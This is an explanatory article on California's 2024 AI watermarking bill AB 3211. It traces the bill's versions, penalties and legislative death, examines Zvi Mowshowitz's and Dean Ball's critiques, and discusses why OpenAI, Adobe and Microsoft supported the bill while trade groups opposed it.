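# Zvi Mowshowitz on AB 3211, California's 2024 AI watermarking bill

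## What AB 3211 would have required, and how it died

Zvi Mowshowitz covers AI news weekly in his Substack newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. In 2024 he read California's AB 3211 clause by clause and published the result as "RTFB: California's AB 3211" (RTFB is an emphatic "read the bill"). The bill, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have required AI developers to mark the content their systems produce and large online platforms to show those marks to users. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz called it "stunningly terrible". He reread the bill in late August 2024, after it had been heavily amended, and opposed it more mildly. It passed the State Assembly with no votes against but stalled in the Senate on the last day for passing bills, and never became law.

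### How software marks a picture

The bill relied on several ways of recording provenance data, which is information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed. While making an image, a generator can add a watermark by slightly shifting the values of many pixels in a pattern that software can detect but people cannot see. It can also attach a signed note to the file, recording which tool made the image and when. The main industry format for these notes is C2PA metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The company can also calculate a digital fingerprint from the image, a short value that will match that of an identical or very similar image, and store it in a database.

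The user posts the image, and the platform reads the C2PA metadata and shows a label. If somebody else then posts a screenshot of it, the screenshot is a new file with none of the metadata, a weakness that Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill* stressed. The watermark is in the pixels, so a decoder (software that reads a watermark or other provenance data) may still find it in the screenshot. But trade associations opposed to the bill told lawmakers that cropping, resizing or screenshotting an image is enough to defeat some watermarks. The fingerprint is stored outside the file, so nobody can strip it, but it helps only if the platform computes a fingerprint for the repost and looks it up in the right database. If all three methods fail, the platform has no provenance data for the picture of a flooded hospital.

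### The problem Wicks wanted to solve

Wicks said she wanted a "comprehensive regulatory framework" against the harms of synthetic or "deep fake" content. She listed financial scams, intimate images made without the subject's consent, disinformation about elections and public health, and a wider loss of trust in what people see online.

Committee staff supplied cases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, described a multinational company that lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong. Scammers had staged a video conference on which every participant except the victim was a fake, among them the chief financial officer ordering transfers. The same analysis reported that manipulated images of 16 eighth-grade students had circulated at a Southern California school. A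 later analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), cited the robocalls of January 2024 in which a voice resembling President Biden's urged New Hampshire voters to skip the presidential primary. (The analysis dates the calls to February, but its own footnote points to a CNN report of 22 January.)

The Assembly analysis summarized the remedy as three steps: label all artificial content, label all real content, and make large platforms display the labels. This plan fits some of these cases better than others, since a label on a social network would not have helped a voter who heard the fake Biden over the telephone.

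### Who would have had to do what

The duties the bill would have imposed changed a good deal across its several versions. The 10 June version, the California Legislature's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), also shows the April wording that it struck out. The last version, dated 23 August, is the Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024), a page in the news organisation's legislative database, reproduces both of these and the 24 June version.

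**AI providers** would have had the heaviest obligations. The bill defined a generative AI provider as any organisation or individual that creates or substantially modifies a generative AI system. It set no minimum size, so a hobbyist who reworked an image model and shared it could fall under the same rules as Google. The April text required providers to put an "imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermark into everything their systems produced, meaning one designed to be as hard to remove as the state of the art allows. The watermark had to include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and which portions were synthetic. The text ranked these items by importance because a small crop or a short sentence cannot hold them all.

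The provider also had to offer the public a free decoder and have outside experts test whether they could strip the watermark from an AI image or use the system to put a false one on a real photograph. These tests had to be done before each new system's release and every year after that. If people could download and modify a model, its provider also had to test whether they could switch the watermarking off. (An earlier draft, of 21 March, had banned the release of any such model.) Providers had to report flaws to the California Department of Technology, which would have enforced the bill, and produce a yearly risk assessment for independent auditors to check. Chatbots had to identify themselves as chatbots and get users' consent before a conversation could start.

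The 10 June text added a duty for systems able to make "potentially deceptive content", meaning synthetic content that a person could reasonably mistake for the real thing. They had to store a fingerprint and provenance data for every such item in an online database that viewers could search.

**Hosting platforms**, sites such as Hugging Face where people download models, could not have offered any system that failed to place maximally indelible watermarks in its output. This clause mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* warned that the clause could seriously hamper their development. The August text would have required only that hosted systems *allow* a provider to apply provenance data, "to the greatest extent possible".

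**Makers of cameras and recorders** would have been responsible for marking real content. The April text called for two watermarks on new devices. One named the manufacturer and was on by default. The other gave the date, the user's name and details of the device, and was off by default. From 10 June, the bill instead called for a single optional watermark, which could not include personal information unless the user chose to add it. All versions required manufacturers to offer updates for older devices where technically feasible.

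**Large online platforms** would have had to read the watermarks and display them. The April text required platforms to label content as fully synthetic, partly synthetic, authentic, authentic with minor changes, or lacking a watermark. It also required them to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to detect AI content whose watermark had been removed or that never had one. The August text dropped that detection duty but still required platforms to show any machine-readable provenance data found in synthetic content, and to label uploads without readable provenance data as having "unknown provenance". Many ordinary photographs would have received that label, since most cameras then in use attached no such data.

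| | April text | 10 June text | 24 June text | August text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Images, video, audio, text | Same | Same | Images, video, audio; only from providers whose systems can make realistic fakes |
| Standard for marking | Maximally indelible watermark | Same | Same | Provenance data "difficult to remove or disassociate" |
| Existing systems | Could stay without watermarks if a decoder recognised their output with 99% accuracy, or if research showed they could not make content that passes as authentic | No exception | No exception | No exception |
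| Incident reporting | Any vulnerability or failure, within 24 hours | Material failures of marking, within 96 hours | Same as 10 June | None; test reports due within 90 days |
| Chatbot consent | Yes, except for chatbots whose output could not pass as authentic | Yes, for all chatbots | Same as 10 June | None |
| Platform threshold | 1 million California users in the past year | Same | Same | 2 million unique monthly California users |
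| Maximum penalty | $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater | Same | $500,000 per violation if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $50,000 | $100,000 and $25,000 (on 22 August still $500,000 and $50,000) |
| Start date | 1 February 2025 for providers, 1 March 2025 for platforms, 1 January 2026 for devices | Same | 1 July 2026 for everyone | 1 July 2026 for everyone |

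The 10 June changes eased some of the burden, but they also deleted the April text's two ways for older systems without watermarks to stay legally available: the decoder with 99% accuracy and the published research.

The cuts to the penalties and the delay came out of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its staff called the April penalties "massive" and "extremely excessive", and by the hearing on 18 June Wicks had agreed to lower them and to delay the whole bill until July 2026. The staff said the delay would let the technology advance and give the Legislature a chance to adjust the law the following year. The 24 June text included both changes, and the maximum penalty for a company with $100 billion in annual revenue fell from $5 billion to $500,000 per violation. No version defined a single violation, so it was unclear whether a thousand unmarked images would count as one violation or a thousand.

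The amendments of 22 August were much larger than the earlier ones. They dropped text content, the chatbot rules, the databases and the audited risk assessments, and renamed the bill from the Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards to the Digital Content Provenance Standards. Providers could now choose among watermarks, metadata and fingerprints. They could also use another company's marking technology and direct the public to another company's decoder, now called a "provenance detection tool". Platforms would have had to report each year on how they moderated deceptive synthetic content.

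The next day's amendments cut the penalties again and added the words "or disassociate" to the standard for marking. A screenshot, like the one of the flooded hospital, doesn't keep the original image's C2PA metadata, so it is doubtful that metadata alone would have met the standard, even though the definition of provenance data expressly included it. But providers were also to take "widely accepted industry standards" into account, which suggests that metadata might have been enough. The August text had also dropped the Department of Technology's duty to write regulations, so no agency was responsible for settling the question before the law took effect.

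### From a unanimous vote to the inactive file

Wicks introduced AB 3211 on 16 February 2024 as a placeholder that made trivial changes to an existing law on website privacy policies. The watermarking provisions replaced that wording on 21 March. Three Assembly committees then approved the bill with no votes against, and on 22 May the full Assembly passed it by 62 to 0, with no vote recorded for the other 18 members. The Assembly passed the April text, which included the penalty of 5% of global revenue.

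The bill drew its first votes against in the Senate. The Judiciary Committee approved it by 8 to 2 on 18 June, and the Governmental Organization Committee by 10 to 2 on 25 June. The latter's staff counted three separate bills on the provenance of AI content that year, one of which, SB 942, became law. On 5 August the Appropriations Committee placed AB 3211 on its suspense file, where it holds costly bills until it can weigh them together. Its staff had warned of costs to the state in the "tens of millions of dollars annually". The Department of Technology's itemised needs in the same document add up to far less, about $1.6 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that. The committee released the bill by 4 to 2 on 15 August.

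After the two rounds of August amendments, the bill was ready for a final Senate vote on 26 August, but the Senate never held it. The last entry in the bill's official history, dated 31 August, is "Ordered to inactive file at the request of Senator Gonzalez."

The inactive file is a list of bills that have reached the floor of a chamber but that nobody currently intends to bring to a vote. A member can take a bill off the list by giving notice, and a bill left there in the first year of California's two-year session can return the next year. But 2024 was the second year, and 31 August was the last day the state constitution allowed either house to pass ordinary bills. The Assembly would also have had to approve the Senate's amendments by then. AB 3211 could not be revived after that date, so it lapsed with the session.

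The official history gives no reason for the request. The Assembly's only floor vote on AB 3211 was the 62 to 0 vote in favour, and the full Senate never voted on passage. Some bill trackers wrongly report that the Assembly rejected the bill.

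## Mowshowitz's two readings of the bill

Mowshowitz took up AB 3211 because others had begun to warn about it. He quoted Dean Ball at the greatest length. Ball was an AI policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. He published a long version of his warning in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and a shorter one in Understanding AI. Mowshowitz quoted the shorter version. Ball had read the 24 June text of the bill, since he gives that version's start date, July 2026.

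### Dean Ball's warning

Ball's main complaint was that the watermark standard would keep changing because it followed the state of the art. The industry might settle on a method by July 2026, and somebody might find a stronger one in January 2027. The bill did not say whether every company would then have to switch, how soon, or what would happen if the stronger method harmed privacy. In Hyperdimensional, he gave the more extreme example of someone inventing a very secure watermark that works only if the picture stays on a web page and nobody can download it. Read literally, the standard could oblige the whole industry to adopt it.

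He also attacked the fingerprint database that the 10 June amendments had added. Almost any competent paragraph from a chatbot could pass for human writing, so a provider would have to log nearly everything its system produced. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't do this, because the model runs on other people's computers and the developer never sees the output. Since the bill had no size threshold and covered text, a graduate student's small model for predicting DNA sequences would also have needed a watermark, even though altering a genome to hide a signal in it is a bad idea.

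The 24 June text does not fully support one of Ball's arguments. He feared that a forger could strip the watermark from a deepfake, upload it and have the platform label it authentic. But the text required platforms to label content without readable provenance data as having "unknown provenance". To have the deepfake labeled authentic, the forger would probably have had to add a false watermark as well as remove the real one.

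Ball advised Wicks to shelve the bill and come back the next year with a narrower one. He also opposed SB 1047, but he thought better of AB 3211, writing that, unlike SB 1047, it "is not fundamentally wrong about anything". Mowshowitz thought SB 1047 was the better bill.

### What Mowshowitz objected to

Mowshowitz's post quotes wording that was added to AB 3211 on 24 June 2024, and it describes SB 1047 as it stood before its mid-August amendments. He must have written the post between those dates.

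Mowshowitz agreed that people should know when they are talking to a machine, did not object to a symbol on AI content, and saw a good argument for cameras that can watermark their pictures. But he was appalled by the bill's drafting, which he thought turned these aims into requirements that nobody could meet or that would pointlessly irritate everyone.

He began with the words "maximally indelible". The law often requires reasonable care, which lets a company weigh the expense of a precaution against its benefit. This definition made no allowance for expense or damage to the product, so the best technique would become the legal minimum. The requirement that watermarks be imperceptible had no qualifier. He couldn't see why the bill needed such a high standard when little harm results if an occasional AI image goes unmarked. Like Ball, he also objected that the duty had no size threshold.

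He thought the rule on flaws was nearly as bad, because twenty-four hours is too short to find out what has gone wrong, let alone fix it. The provider also had to notify affected users, so he thought a report would amount to a public announcement.

He expected ordinary users to face something like Europe's cookie pop-ups. A chatbot would have to get consent before each conversation and display a notice throughout, which would permanently take up a line of text on a phone. He took some comfort from a clause exempting chatbots that could not produce "inauthentic content", meaning synthetic content that someone could mistake for human work. He hoped it would spare assistants with plainly robotic voices, such as Siri.

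The rules for platforms also covered human content. Every audio clip would need a spoken label at the beginning and end, even if only to identify it as human-made. Users would have to declare whether each upload was synthetic. Messaging services counted as platforms, so Mowshowitz wondered whether each text message was an upload. He proposed a much simpler rule, under which platforms would label AI content when they found a watermark, perhaps mark doubtful cases, and leave the rest alone.

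The bill also included fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mowshowitz gave figures of about $7 billion for Meta and $15 billion for Google. These fit the companies' 2023 revenue, which was about $135 billion for Meta and $307 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, making 5% roughly $6.7 billion and $15.4 billion.

Mowshowitz explained the Assembly's 62 to 0 vote by saying that a few committee chairs and other powerful members can block legislation, while most members will vote for almost anything that reaches them and rely on the governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto bad bills. If so, the vote is poor evidence that 62 members thought the bill was sound. Ball gave a compatible explanation, describing Sacramento as insular and admitting that people in AI, himself included, had given SB 1047 nearly all their attention.

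Later events only partly fit Mowshowitz's theory. The Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the penalties and got them cut, rather than leaving the bill for Newsom to deal with. But the bill stopped at one senator's request, without a floor vote, which is close to the procedural veto Mowshowitz had described.

### The contrast with SB 1047

Mowshowitz supported SB 1047, whose opponents were making many of the same criticisms he was now making of AB 3211, so he compared the two bills. SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophes and applied only to new models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It required "reasonable assurance" from developers, a standard he considered close to reasonable care, and its rules on who is responsible for a modified open-weight model had been through several rounds of debate. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 24 under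 AB 3211, even though the incident could be far more serious. SB 1047 did not tie its fines to global revenue.

Mowshowitz wanted readers to judge each bill by its provisions instead of treating all AI regulation as equally good or bad. His comparison supports this, since hobbyists had a good deal to fear from AB 3211 but nothing from SB 1047. However, two of the differences he cited were already out of date. From 10 June AB 3211 allowed 96 hours for reports, longer than SB 1047 did, and on 24 June it lost the fine based on revenue.

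### Which version he had read

The successive versions on the CalMatters page show that nearly all the clauses in Mowshowitz's walk-through come from the April text. That version contains the clause about a decoder with 99% accuracy, the 24-hour rule and the definition of "inauthentic content" as he quoted them. The California Legislature's 10 June text strikes out all three. His remark that the bottom half of the page was deleted text also fits the April version, where the discarded March draft follows the new wording.

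His definition of a "large online platform" is the exception. It includes the words "media platform as defined in Section 22675", which entered the bill on 24 June. Wicks had agreed to add them at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing stage, according to a footnote in the California Legislature's analysis. In his post, Mowshowitz runs the old and new wordings together as "social network,media platform", as happens when somebody copies a marked-up page and loses the strikethrough. So he had copied at least one definition from the 24 June text, which was already public when he wrote.

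Near the top of his post, Mowshowitz quoted Ball's complaint about the fingerprint database, which is subdivision (b) of the providers' duties in the June texts. His own walk-through doesn't mention the database, and it describes subdivision (b) as the exception for older systems. That matches the April text, which had no database yet, and is another clue that he was reading that version.

Mowshowitz was right about what the Assembly had passed, and his astonishment at the vote was fair, but he was wrong to present that version as the bill in its "current form".

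Most of his objections still applied to the 24 June text. It required maximally indelible watermarks, had no size threshold and banned hosting systems without watermarks. It also required platforms to label human content and to announce the label twice in every audio clip. The chatbot rules had become stricter than he thought, because the 10 June amendments had deleted the exemption he hoped would protect Siri.

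The objections that no longer applied, or applied with less force, were these:

- **The fines.** At the new maximum of $500,000, the state would have needed about 14,000 intentional violations to reach the $7 billion he feared for Meta.
- **The 24-hour rule.** Providers now had 96 hours. Even the April text was milder than his account of it. Where full disclosure could endanger public safety, it let a provider publish a summary or hold back the public notice for up to 30 days.
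- **The declaration for every upload.** From 10 June, platforms had to ask only when they could not read any provenance data in the upload. Since few cameras attached any, most people would still have met the question often.
- **The exception for older systems.** With it gone, the bill was harsher on those systems than he thought.

Mowshowitz had complained in the same post that SB 1047's critics were attacking provisions not in the bill, which makes his own mistake somewhat awkward. His was smaller, since the provisions he attacked had been in AB 3211 when it passed one chamber. But anyone who used the post to lobby a senator in July would have been arguing partly against clauses the Senate had already removed.

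### Would it have banned existing models?

Mowshowitz's most serious criticism was that the April text banned essentially all existing language models and most other generative AI. He argued that no existing system could use either of the two exceptions for systems without watermarks. One required a decoder with 99% accuracy, which nobody knew how to build. The other required the provider to publish proof that its model could not make content that passes for human work, which no honest provider could do because every model worth using can make such content.

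Mowshowitz was right about the proof, since a plain, well-written email would have counted as inauthentic content under the bill's definition. His claim about the decoder is technical, and he qualified it in August after learning that OpenAI thought it could build one.

The legal reading is weaker. The 99% clause was an exception only for older systems that did "not have watermarking capabilities". A provider that added a compliant watermark to an existing system would have met the ordinary duty and not needed the exception. This is at least conceivable for a company that runs its model on its own servers, because it controls everything between the model and the user. OpenAI, for instance, could have kept its image generator on sale if it had started watermarking the pictures before the 1 February 2025 deadline. The April text therefore banned existing systems only if their providers neither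 watermarked the output nor qualified for the exception.

How much difference this makes depends on whether a good enough watermark existed. Trade associations told the Senate that no program could watermark text. If they were right, chatbots could not have used this option, and Mowshowitz's conclusion would still hold for them. But the standard required only the state of the art, so where that was poor, a provider could have argued that a poor watermark was enough. In that case, the moving standard that worried Ball would have helped providers.

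Mowshowitz's reading was better supported for open-weight models. The hosting rule made no exception for older systems, so even a model whose developer had published a 99% decoder would have had to leave Hugging Face. Developers could have uploaded new versions with watermarking built in, but they would have had to do this for each model, and many old models have no maintainer. Mowshowitz thought the rule covered every model then in existence. In Understanding AI, Ball estimated that it covered most of those on Hugging Face, and he wasn't certain that a downloadable model counted as a "system".

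Mowshowitz also asked who would be responsible if a user altered an open-weight model so that it stopped watermarking. He guessed that the user would become the provider, since the definition included anyone who "substantially modifies" a system. But if the developer had made the watermark a simple setting that anyone could switch off, he doubted that switching it off would count as a substantial modification. He said that he did not know, and that the uncertainty would itself scare developers.

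The bill would probably have let a developer release a model whose watermarking others could remove, although its text did not explicitly allow this. The Assembly dropped the March draft's ban on such models but kept the duty to test for that weakness. The duty would make little sense if every release that failed the test were illegal.

The June versions of the bill no longer contained the disputed exception. Providers would have had to add a watermark to any existing system that lacked one or withdraw the system from the market, though after 24 June the bill gave them until July 2026 to do so.

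### The second reading

Mowshowitz had meant to leave AB 3211 alone after that. In late August he learned that OpenAI supported it, and he added a postscript about it to his post "SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211". California publishes its bills with the changes marked, so this time he went through the changes.

Mowshowitz thought the biggest change was the removal of text, which took chatbots and other language models out of the bill. He also noted that fewer websites now counted as large platforms, that providers could rely on another company's detection tool, and that several disclosure rules he had thought crazy were gone. Audio clips no longer needed two announcements. Users no longer had to declare what they uploaded, because the platform would look for provenance data and report the origin as unknown if it found none.

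Mowshowitz's summary of the "old version" still described the April text, with its 24-hour rule and its fine of 5% of revenue, and skipped the June texts. His list of changes also leaves out the new penalties, which the August text caps at $100,000 per violation. A reader of the postscript could easily have believed that the old fine still applied.

The list also omits the new hosting rule, as a commenter on the post noticed. Mowshowitz had written that hosting platforms were responsible for ensuring indelible watermarks. The commenter quoted the softer August wording and pointed out that it did not require sites to make the marks indelible. The commenter was right about the August text, but Mowshowitz's line came from his summary of the old version, which it described fairly. His mistake was not telling readers that the rule had changed.

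Mowshowitz now called the bill a vast improvement and no longer expected anything dramatic if it passed. He still opposed it because he did not think deepfakes were a big enough problem to justify so much annoyance, and he saw a small risk that the burden would be much broader than it looked. He also expected the federal government to deal with deepfakes if they got worse, and thought that acting a little late would do no great harm.

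Mowshowitz accepted that someone could reasonably reach the opposite verdict, but they would have to believe that fake audio and video were a serious problem in the short term and that California was the right government to regulate the systems producing them. In his first post, the text of the bill had been enough to settle the matter for him. Now the disagreement was mostly about how much harm deepfakes were doing.

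His trust in Washington seems to conflict with the rest of the post, where he backs SB 1047 partly because he does not expect Congress to pass anything like it soon. The two views are compatible if Congress tends to act only after people have been visibly hurt. Congress could still pass a law after a wave of deepfake scams, but it might be too late after a catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 addressed. However, he has no patience with anyone who supported AB 3211 but opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that AI regulation belongs to the federal government, as OpenAI did.

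## The case for the bill, and why industry divided

In a statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which analyzed the bill in June, Wicks conceded that "no system is perfect" but argued that watermarks, testing and mandatory disclosure would together make deception much harder and riskier. Ball worried about the bill's changing standard, but Wicks considered it a strength because forgers would keep improving too.

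The strength of her argument depends on who makes the fakes. Someone who makes one with a popular image generator and posts it unaltered leaves the marks in place, perhaps without knowing they exist, but a professional can strip them or use an old open-weight model that never added any. Marking would therefore work best against careless or casual deception.

### The sponsor and its allies

The bill's sponsor was an advocacy group, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. Its argument appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024), which senators received for the last day of the session. The group pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to develop ways of authenticating content, and said it had taken advice from regulators who worked on that law. It argued that the federal government had only issued an executive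 order asking for guidance and secured some voluntary promises from companies, and that California, as the industry's home, could set the rules for the whole country.

By June the sponsor had 14 allies, including the service workers' union SEIU California, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. In a letter, the coalition cited deepfakes in elections in Bangladesh, Slovakia and Argentina, a fake photograph that moved the US stock market by showing an attack on the Pentagon, and fake sexual images of Taylor Swift. The coalition admitted that labels would not end these harms but said they could "dramatically reduce" them.

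The Pentagon picture is the coalition's best example. It did its damage because people briefly believed it, and a label on the first posts might have kept them from believing it. The Swift images are a poor example because they humiliated her whether or not anyone thought they were real, so a label reading "synthetic" would have changed little.

Committee staff also raised the problem scholars call the "liar's dividend." Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as AI. Marks from cameras would help an honest witness show that a recording is real. But those marks were optional, and a liar could have pointed to the "unknown provenance" label on a real video that had no such mark.

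### A performer's reply to Mowshowitz

Erik Passoja, a member of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, gave the fullest defence of the bill that Mowshowitz received, in the comments under Mowshowitz's first post. Passoja said that his digital identity was his only source of income and that he was about to travel to Sacramento to support the bill. He wrote that a voice actor who loses his voice will never work again, while a carpenter who loses his can still build. He also imagined a faked doctor telling a patient to double a dose, and a faked parent persuading a school to release a child.

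Passoja rejected the comparison with cookie pop-ups in *RTFB California's AB 3211*, because people need to know when they are talking to a machine. He thought fines tied to revenue were proportionate to the harm, but he accepted that the 24-hour reporting rule and the uncertainty over open-weight models were valid concerns.

His main argument was that the technology already existed. Cinemas had used watermarks as standard since 2005, and he had worked with a company that could identify voices with 99% accuracy, even in live performance. Neither example quite fits. Film studios use watermarks to trace pirated copies, and they can keep their detection software private. AB 3211 required a free public decoder, so a forger could keep altering a file until the decoder stopped finding the mark. The April text's 99% exception called for recognising whether a particular AI system had produced a picture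 or a paragraph, which is a different task from recognising whose voice is on a recording.

Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from copyright, arguing that people had broken copyright watermarks and would break these too. Passoja agreed that watermarking alone would not work. He wanted to combine it with a blockchain record and a system for managing performers' consent, neither of which the bill required.

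Mowshowitz thanked Passoja and said he had not previously seen anyone support the bill. He saw two arguments in Passoja's case. The first was that deepfakes were so dangerous that society should accept a great deal of damage to generative AI, much as the courts had shut down the music-sharing service Napster before legal streaming arrived. Mowshowitz left readers to judge that argument. The second was that the bill's duties were lighter than Mowshowitz had claimed. He thought they disagreed about the facts here, because Passoja believed in technologies that Mowshowitz did not think existed or could be built soon. He asked anyone technical who thought a language model could meet either of the April exceptions to explain how. Passoja replied with his voice-recognition example, which did not answer the question about text.

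### The trade groups and Oakland Privacy

The organised opposition came from TechNet, a technology trade association, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice. Before the Assembly's vote in May, TechNet urged members to reject the April text in its *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024). It argued that no program could watermark text, so that part of the bill was impossible to obey. It also argued that marks on pictures were easy to strip, and that researchers at the University of Maryland had also inserted false ones. TechNet added that a platform could mark what its own AI tools made but could not reliably detect the output of other companies' tools.

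TechNet wanted California to rely on simple disclosure while it waited for federal standards, which President Biden's executive order had told the Department of Commerce to work on. But disclosure also depends on good faith, and TechNet had criticized watermarks for the same reason. The order did not require companies to use the standards and techniques it asked for, so the state could have ended up waiting for a rule that never came. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

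The alert also argued that users would stop noticing labels if every picture carried one, and that the bill treated satire and art made with AI as suspect. The bill let platforms consider a user's typing rhythm when judging whether a text was human, which TechNet said only spyware could measure. This was an exaggeration, because a website can time the keystrokes in its own text box, though many users would still dislike being timed. TechNet also compared the bill's fines with the penalties in AB 2839, a bill against deceptive election media. Someone who set out to mislead voters would owe damages under AB 2839, while a company that tried and failed to comply with AB 3211 could be fined 5% of its global revenue.

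The claim about text did not last. On 14 May Google announced that its SynthID system could watermark AI-generated text. In a letter of 11 June, TechNet (2024) called text watermarking "still in its infancy" and the duty "nearly impossible" to meet, though later in the letter it still insisted that platforms "cannot watermark text content".

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, opposed the bill separately. It thought duties on all AI content were too broad, and it asked Wicks to focus on the most troublesome kinds and to avoid writing particular technologies into law. The August amendments partly met both requests by no longer covering text and by letting providers choose among several kinds of marking. The Senate packet still lists the group as an opponent on 25 August, but this is weak evidence that the amended bill had failed to satisfy it, because the packet's quotations from both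 sides were out of date. It quotes the sponsor praising a "phased-in" bill, though every duty now began on the same day, and it quotes the trade groups from their spring letters.

The trade groups did respond to the bill's new wording. TechNet's *CA AB 3211 Senate Floor Letter Oppose* (2024), dated 26 August, thanked Wicks for "significant progress" and no longer mentioned text. Most of the remaining objections concerned platforms and camera makers. TechNet said labelling other people's images might be "close to technically feasible", but labelling their video and audio was not. Only a handful of cameras could attach provenance data, so it proposed that each manufacturer offer at least one model with the feature instead of building it into all of them. It also feared that the full test reports companies had to send to the state would become a guide for attackers if leaked, and asked for a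 right to remove sensitive details.

The objections about cameras and test reports were reasonable, but TechNet overstated the duty on platforms. It wrote that they would have to attach provenance data to every upload, when they only had to look for it. Platforms would still have had to scan every upload, and most uploads would have been labeled, so the amendments did less to address TechNet's worry about label fatigue than its worry about feasibility. In September 2025, TechNet made a similar case against Wicks's next provenance bill, AB 853, arguing that the industry was still developing its standards and that rigid mandates would get in the way (TechNet, 2025).

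### OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft change the picture

On the day TechNet sent its August letter, Reuters reported that OpenAI supported the bill. Tong, in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, quoted a letter to Wicks from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that new technology and standards could help people "avoid confusion between human-generated and photorealistic AI-generated content", and that transparency about the origin of content mattered especially in an election year. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California’s AI Watermarking Bill*, reported that Adobe and Microsoft had sent similar letters, which the news site TechCrunch had seen. Mowshowitz spent several days asking officials for OpenAI's letter but did not get it.

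ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* pointed out that all three companies belonged to BSA, a software trade group that had called AB 3211 "unworkable" earlier in the year. The companies supported a very different version of the bill from the one BSA had criticised. BSA's letter is dated 9 April (BSA, 2024), nine days before the April text existed, so it was criticising the March draft. One of its complaints was the short deadline for reporting watermark failures, which the August amendments removed. BSA had also said that it did not object to watermarking as such.

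Whether OpenAI's support came before or after those amendments is unknown. OpenAI was not among the supporters listed for the 18 June hearing, but it was on the list that Senate staff verified on 25 August, two days after the last changes. Kwon's word "photorealistic" fits the August text, which covered only systems able to make realistic fakes, but he could have chosen it earlier. Companies also often promise support in return for amendments, so OpenAI could have seen the new wording before the public did. Microsoft was not on the 25 August list, so its letter probably came later.

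Besides OpenAI and Adobe, the newcomers on that list were Digimarc and Steg.AI. Both sell watermarking technology, so a legal duty to mark content would have brought them customers.

The industry seems to have divided largely according to whom the bill would burden most. After August, providers had fairly light duties, while platforms still had to scan and label uploads and manufacturers still had to change their devices. OpenAI did not run a social network or make cameras in 2024. Google and Meta, which owned some of the largest platforms affected, were not on the list of supporters, although both had promised the White House in July 2023 to develop marking for AI audio and video. Microsoft fits this pattern less well, because it owned LinkedIn and would probably have had platform duties too. But Microsoft and Adobe were both founders of the group behind C2PA metadata, and the bill would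 have encouraged other companies to adopt that kind of marking.

### Three possible motives for OpenAI

Mowshowitz offered three explanations for OpenAI's endorsement.

The first was that OpenAI wanted to head off other bills. If Governor Newsom felt he had to sign something on AI, signing AB 3211 might let him reject SB 1047. The timing fits, since OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 is dated 21 August. But that letter, also signed by Kwon and copied to Newsom, does not mention AB 3211, though it was an obvious place to recommend it as the better bill. Newsom could also have signed both bills or neither. Nothing public supports the theory, but it remains possible because OpenAI may have lobbied privately.

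The second was competitive advantage. OpenAI had an unreleased watermark for ChatGPT's text, and Mowshowitz believed that no other company had anything similar. If so, a law requiring everyone to watermark text would have hurt OpenAI's rivals more. He said the old version of the bill would have had this effect. The August version did not cover text, so the advantage had disappeared by the time he wrote. He was also wrong that no other company had a similar watermark, given Google's announcement in May. The theory holds only if OpenAI decided to support the bill while it still covered text, which is one reason the missing date matters.

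OpenAI would still have had some advantage under the bill, because it had already announced that it would add C2PA metadata to images from ChatGPT and its DALL-E 3 model. Complying would have cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company starting from nothing. But small providers could have narrowed the gap by using another company's tools, and Google would have been just as well placed as OpenAI.

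Mowshowitz's last explanation was that OpenAI simply thought the bill was a good idea, though he doubted that this was the main reason. The 2023 White House promises, which OpenAI also signed, make it more plausible than he allowed. The companies agreed to develop marking for AI-generated audio and video, and tools to detect whether their systems had made a given item. The promises didn't cover text, or content that nobody would mistake for reality. The August text of the bill largely made these promises compulsory for providers and added outside testing and fines, so OpenAI was endorsing roughly what it had already said it would do. This doesn't prove that OpenAI believed in the bill, because a company can easily support a rule that requires little of it and falls mostly on others. But it explains the endorsement without assuming a plot against SB 1047 or a hidden monopoly on watermarks.

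### A state law or a federal one?

Mowshowitz also accused OpenAI of inconsistency. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its letter of 21 August, argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. OpenAI said that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them. It added that state bodies would compete for the same few experts and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. Mowshowitz replied that AB 3211 was just as much a national law in effect, since companies would have to follow it everywhere. The bill's sponsor had made a similar point, praising California's power to "drive nationwide change".

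OpenAI had an answer in the same letter, where it recognised "a role for states to play" through targeted laws and named deepfakes and bias in hiring as suitable subjects. It drew this distinction before Reuters reported the endorsement, so it was not an excuse it invented afterwards. The distinction is also reasonable as far as national security goes, because a state technology department is better placed to check labels on pictures than to assess a biological weapons risk.

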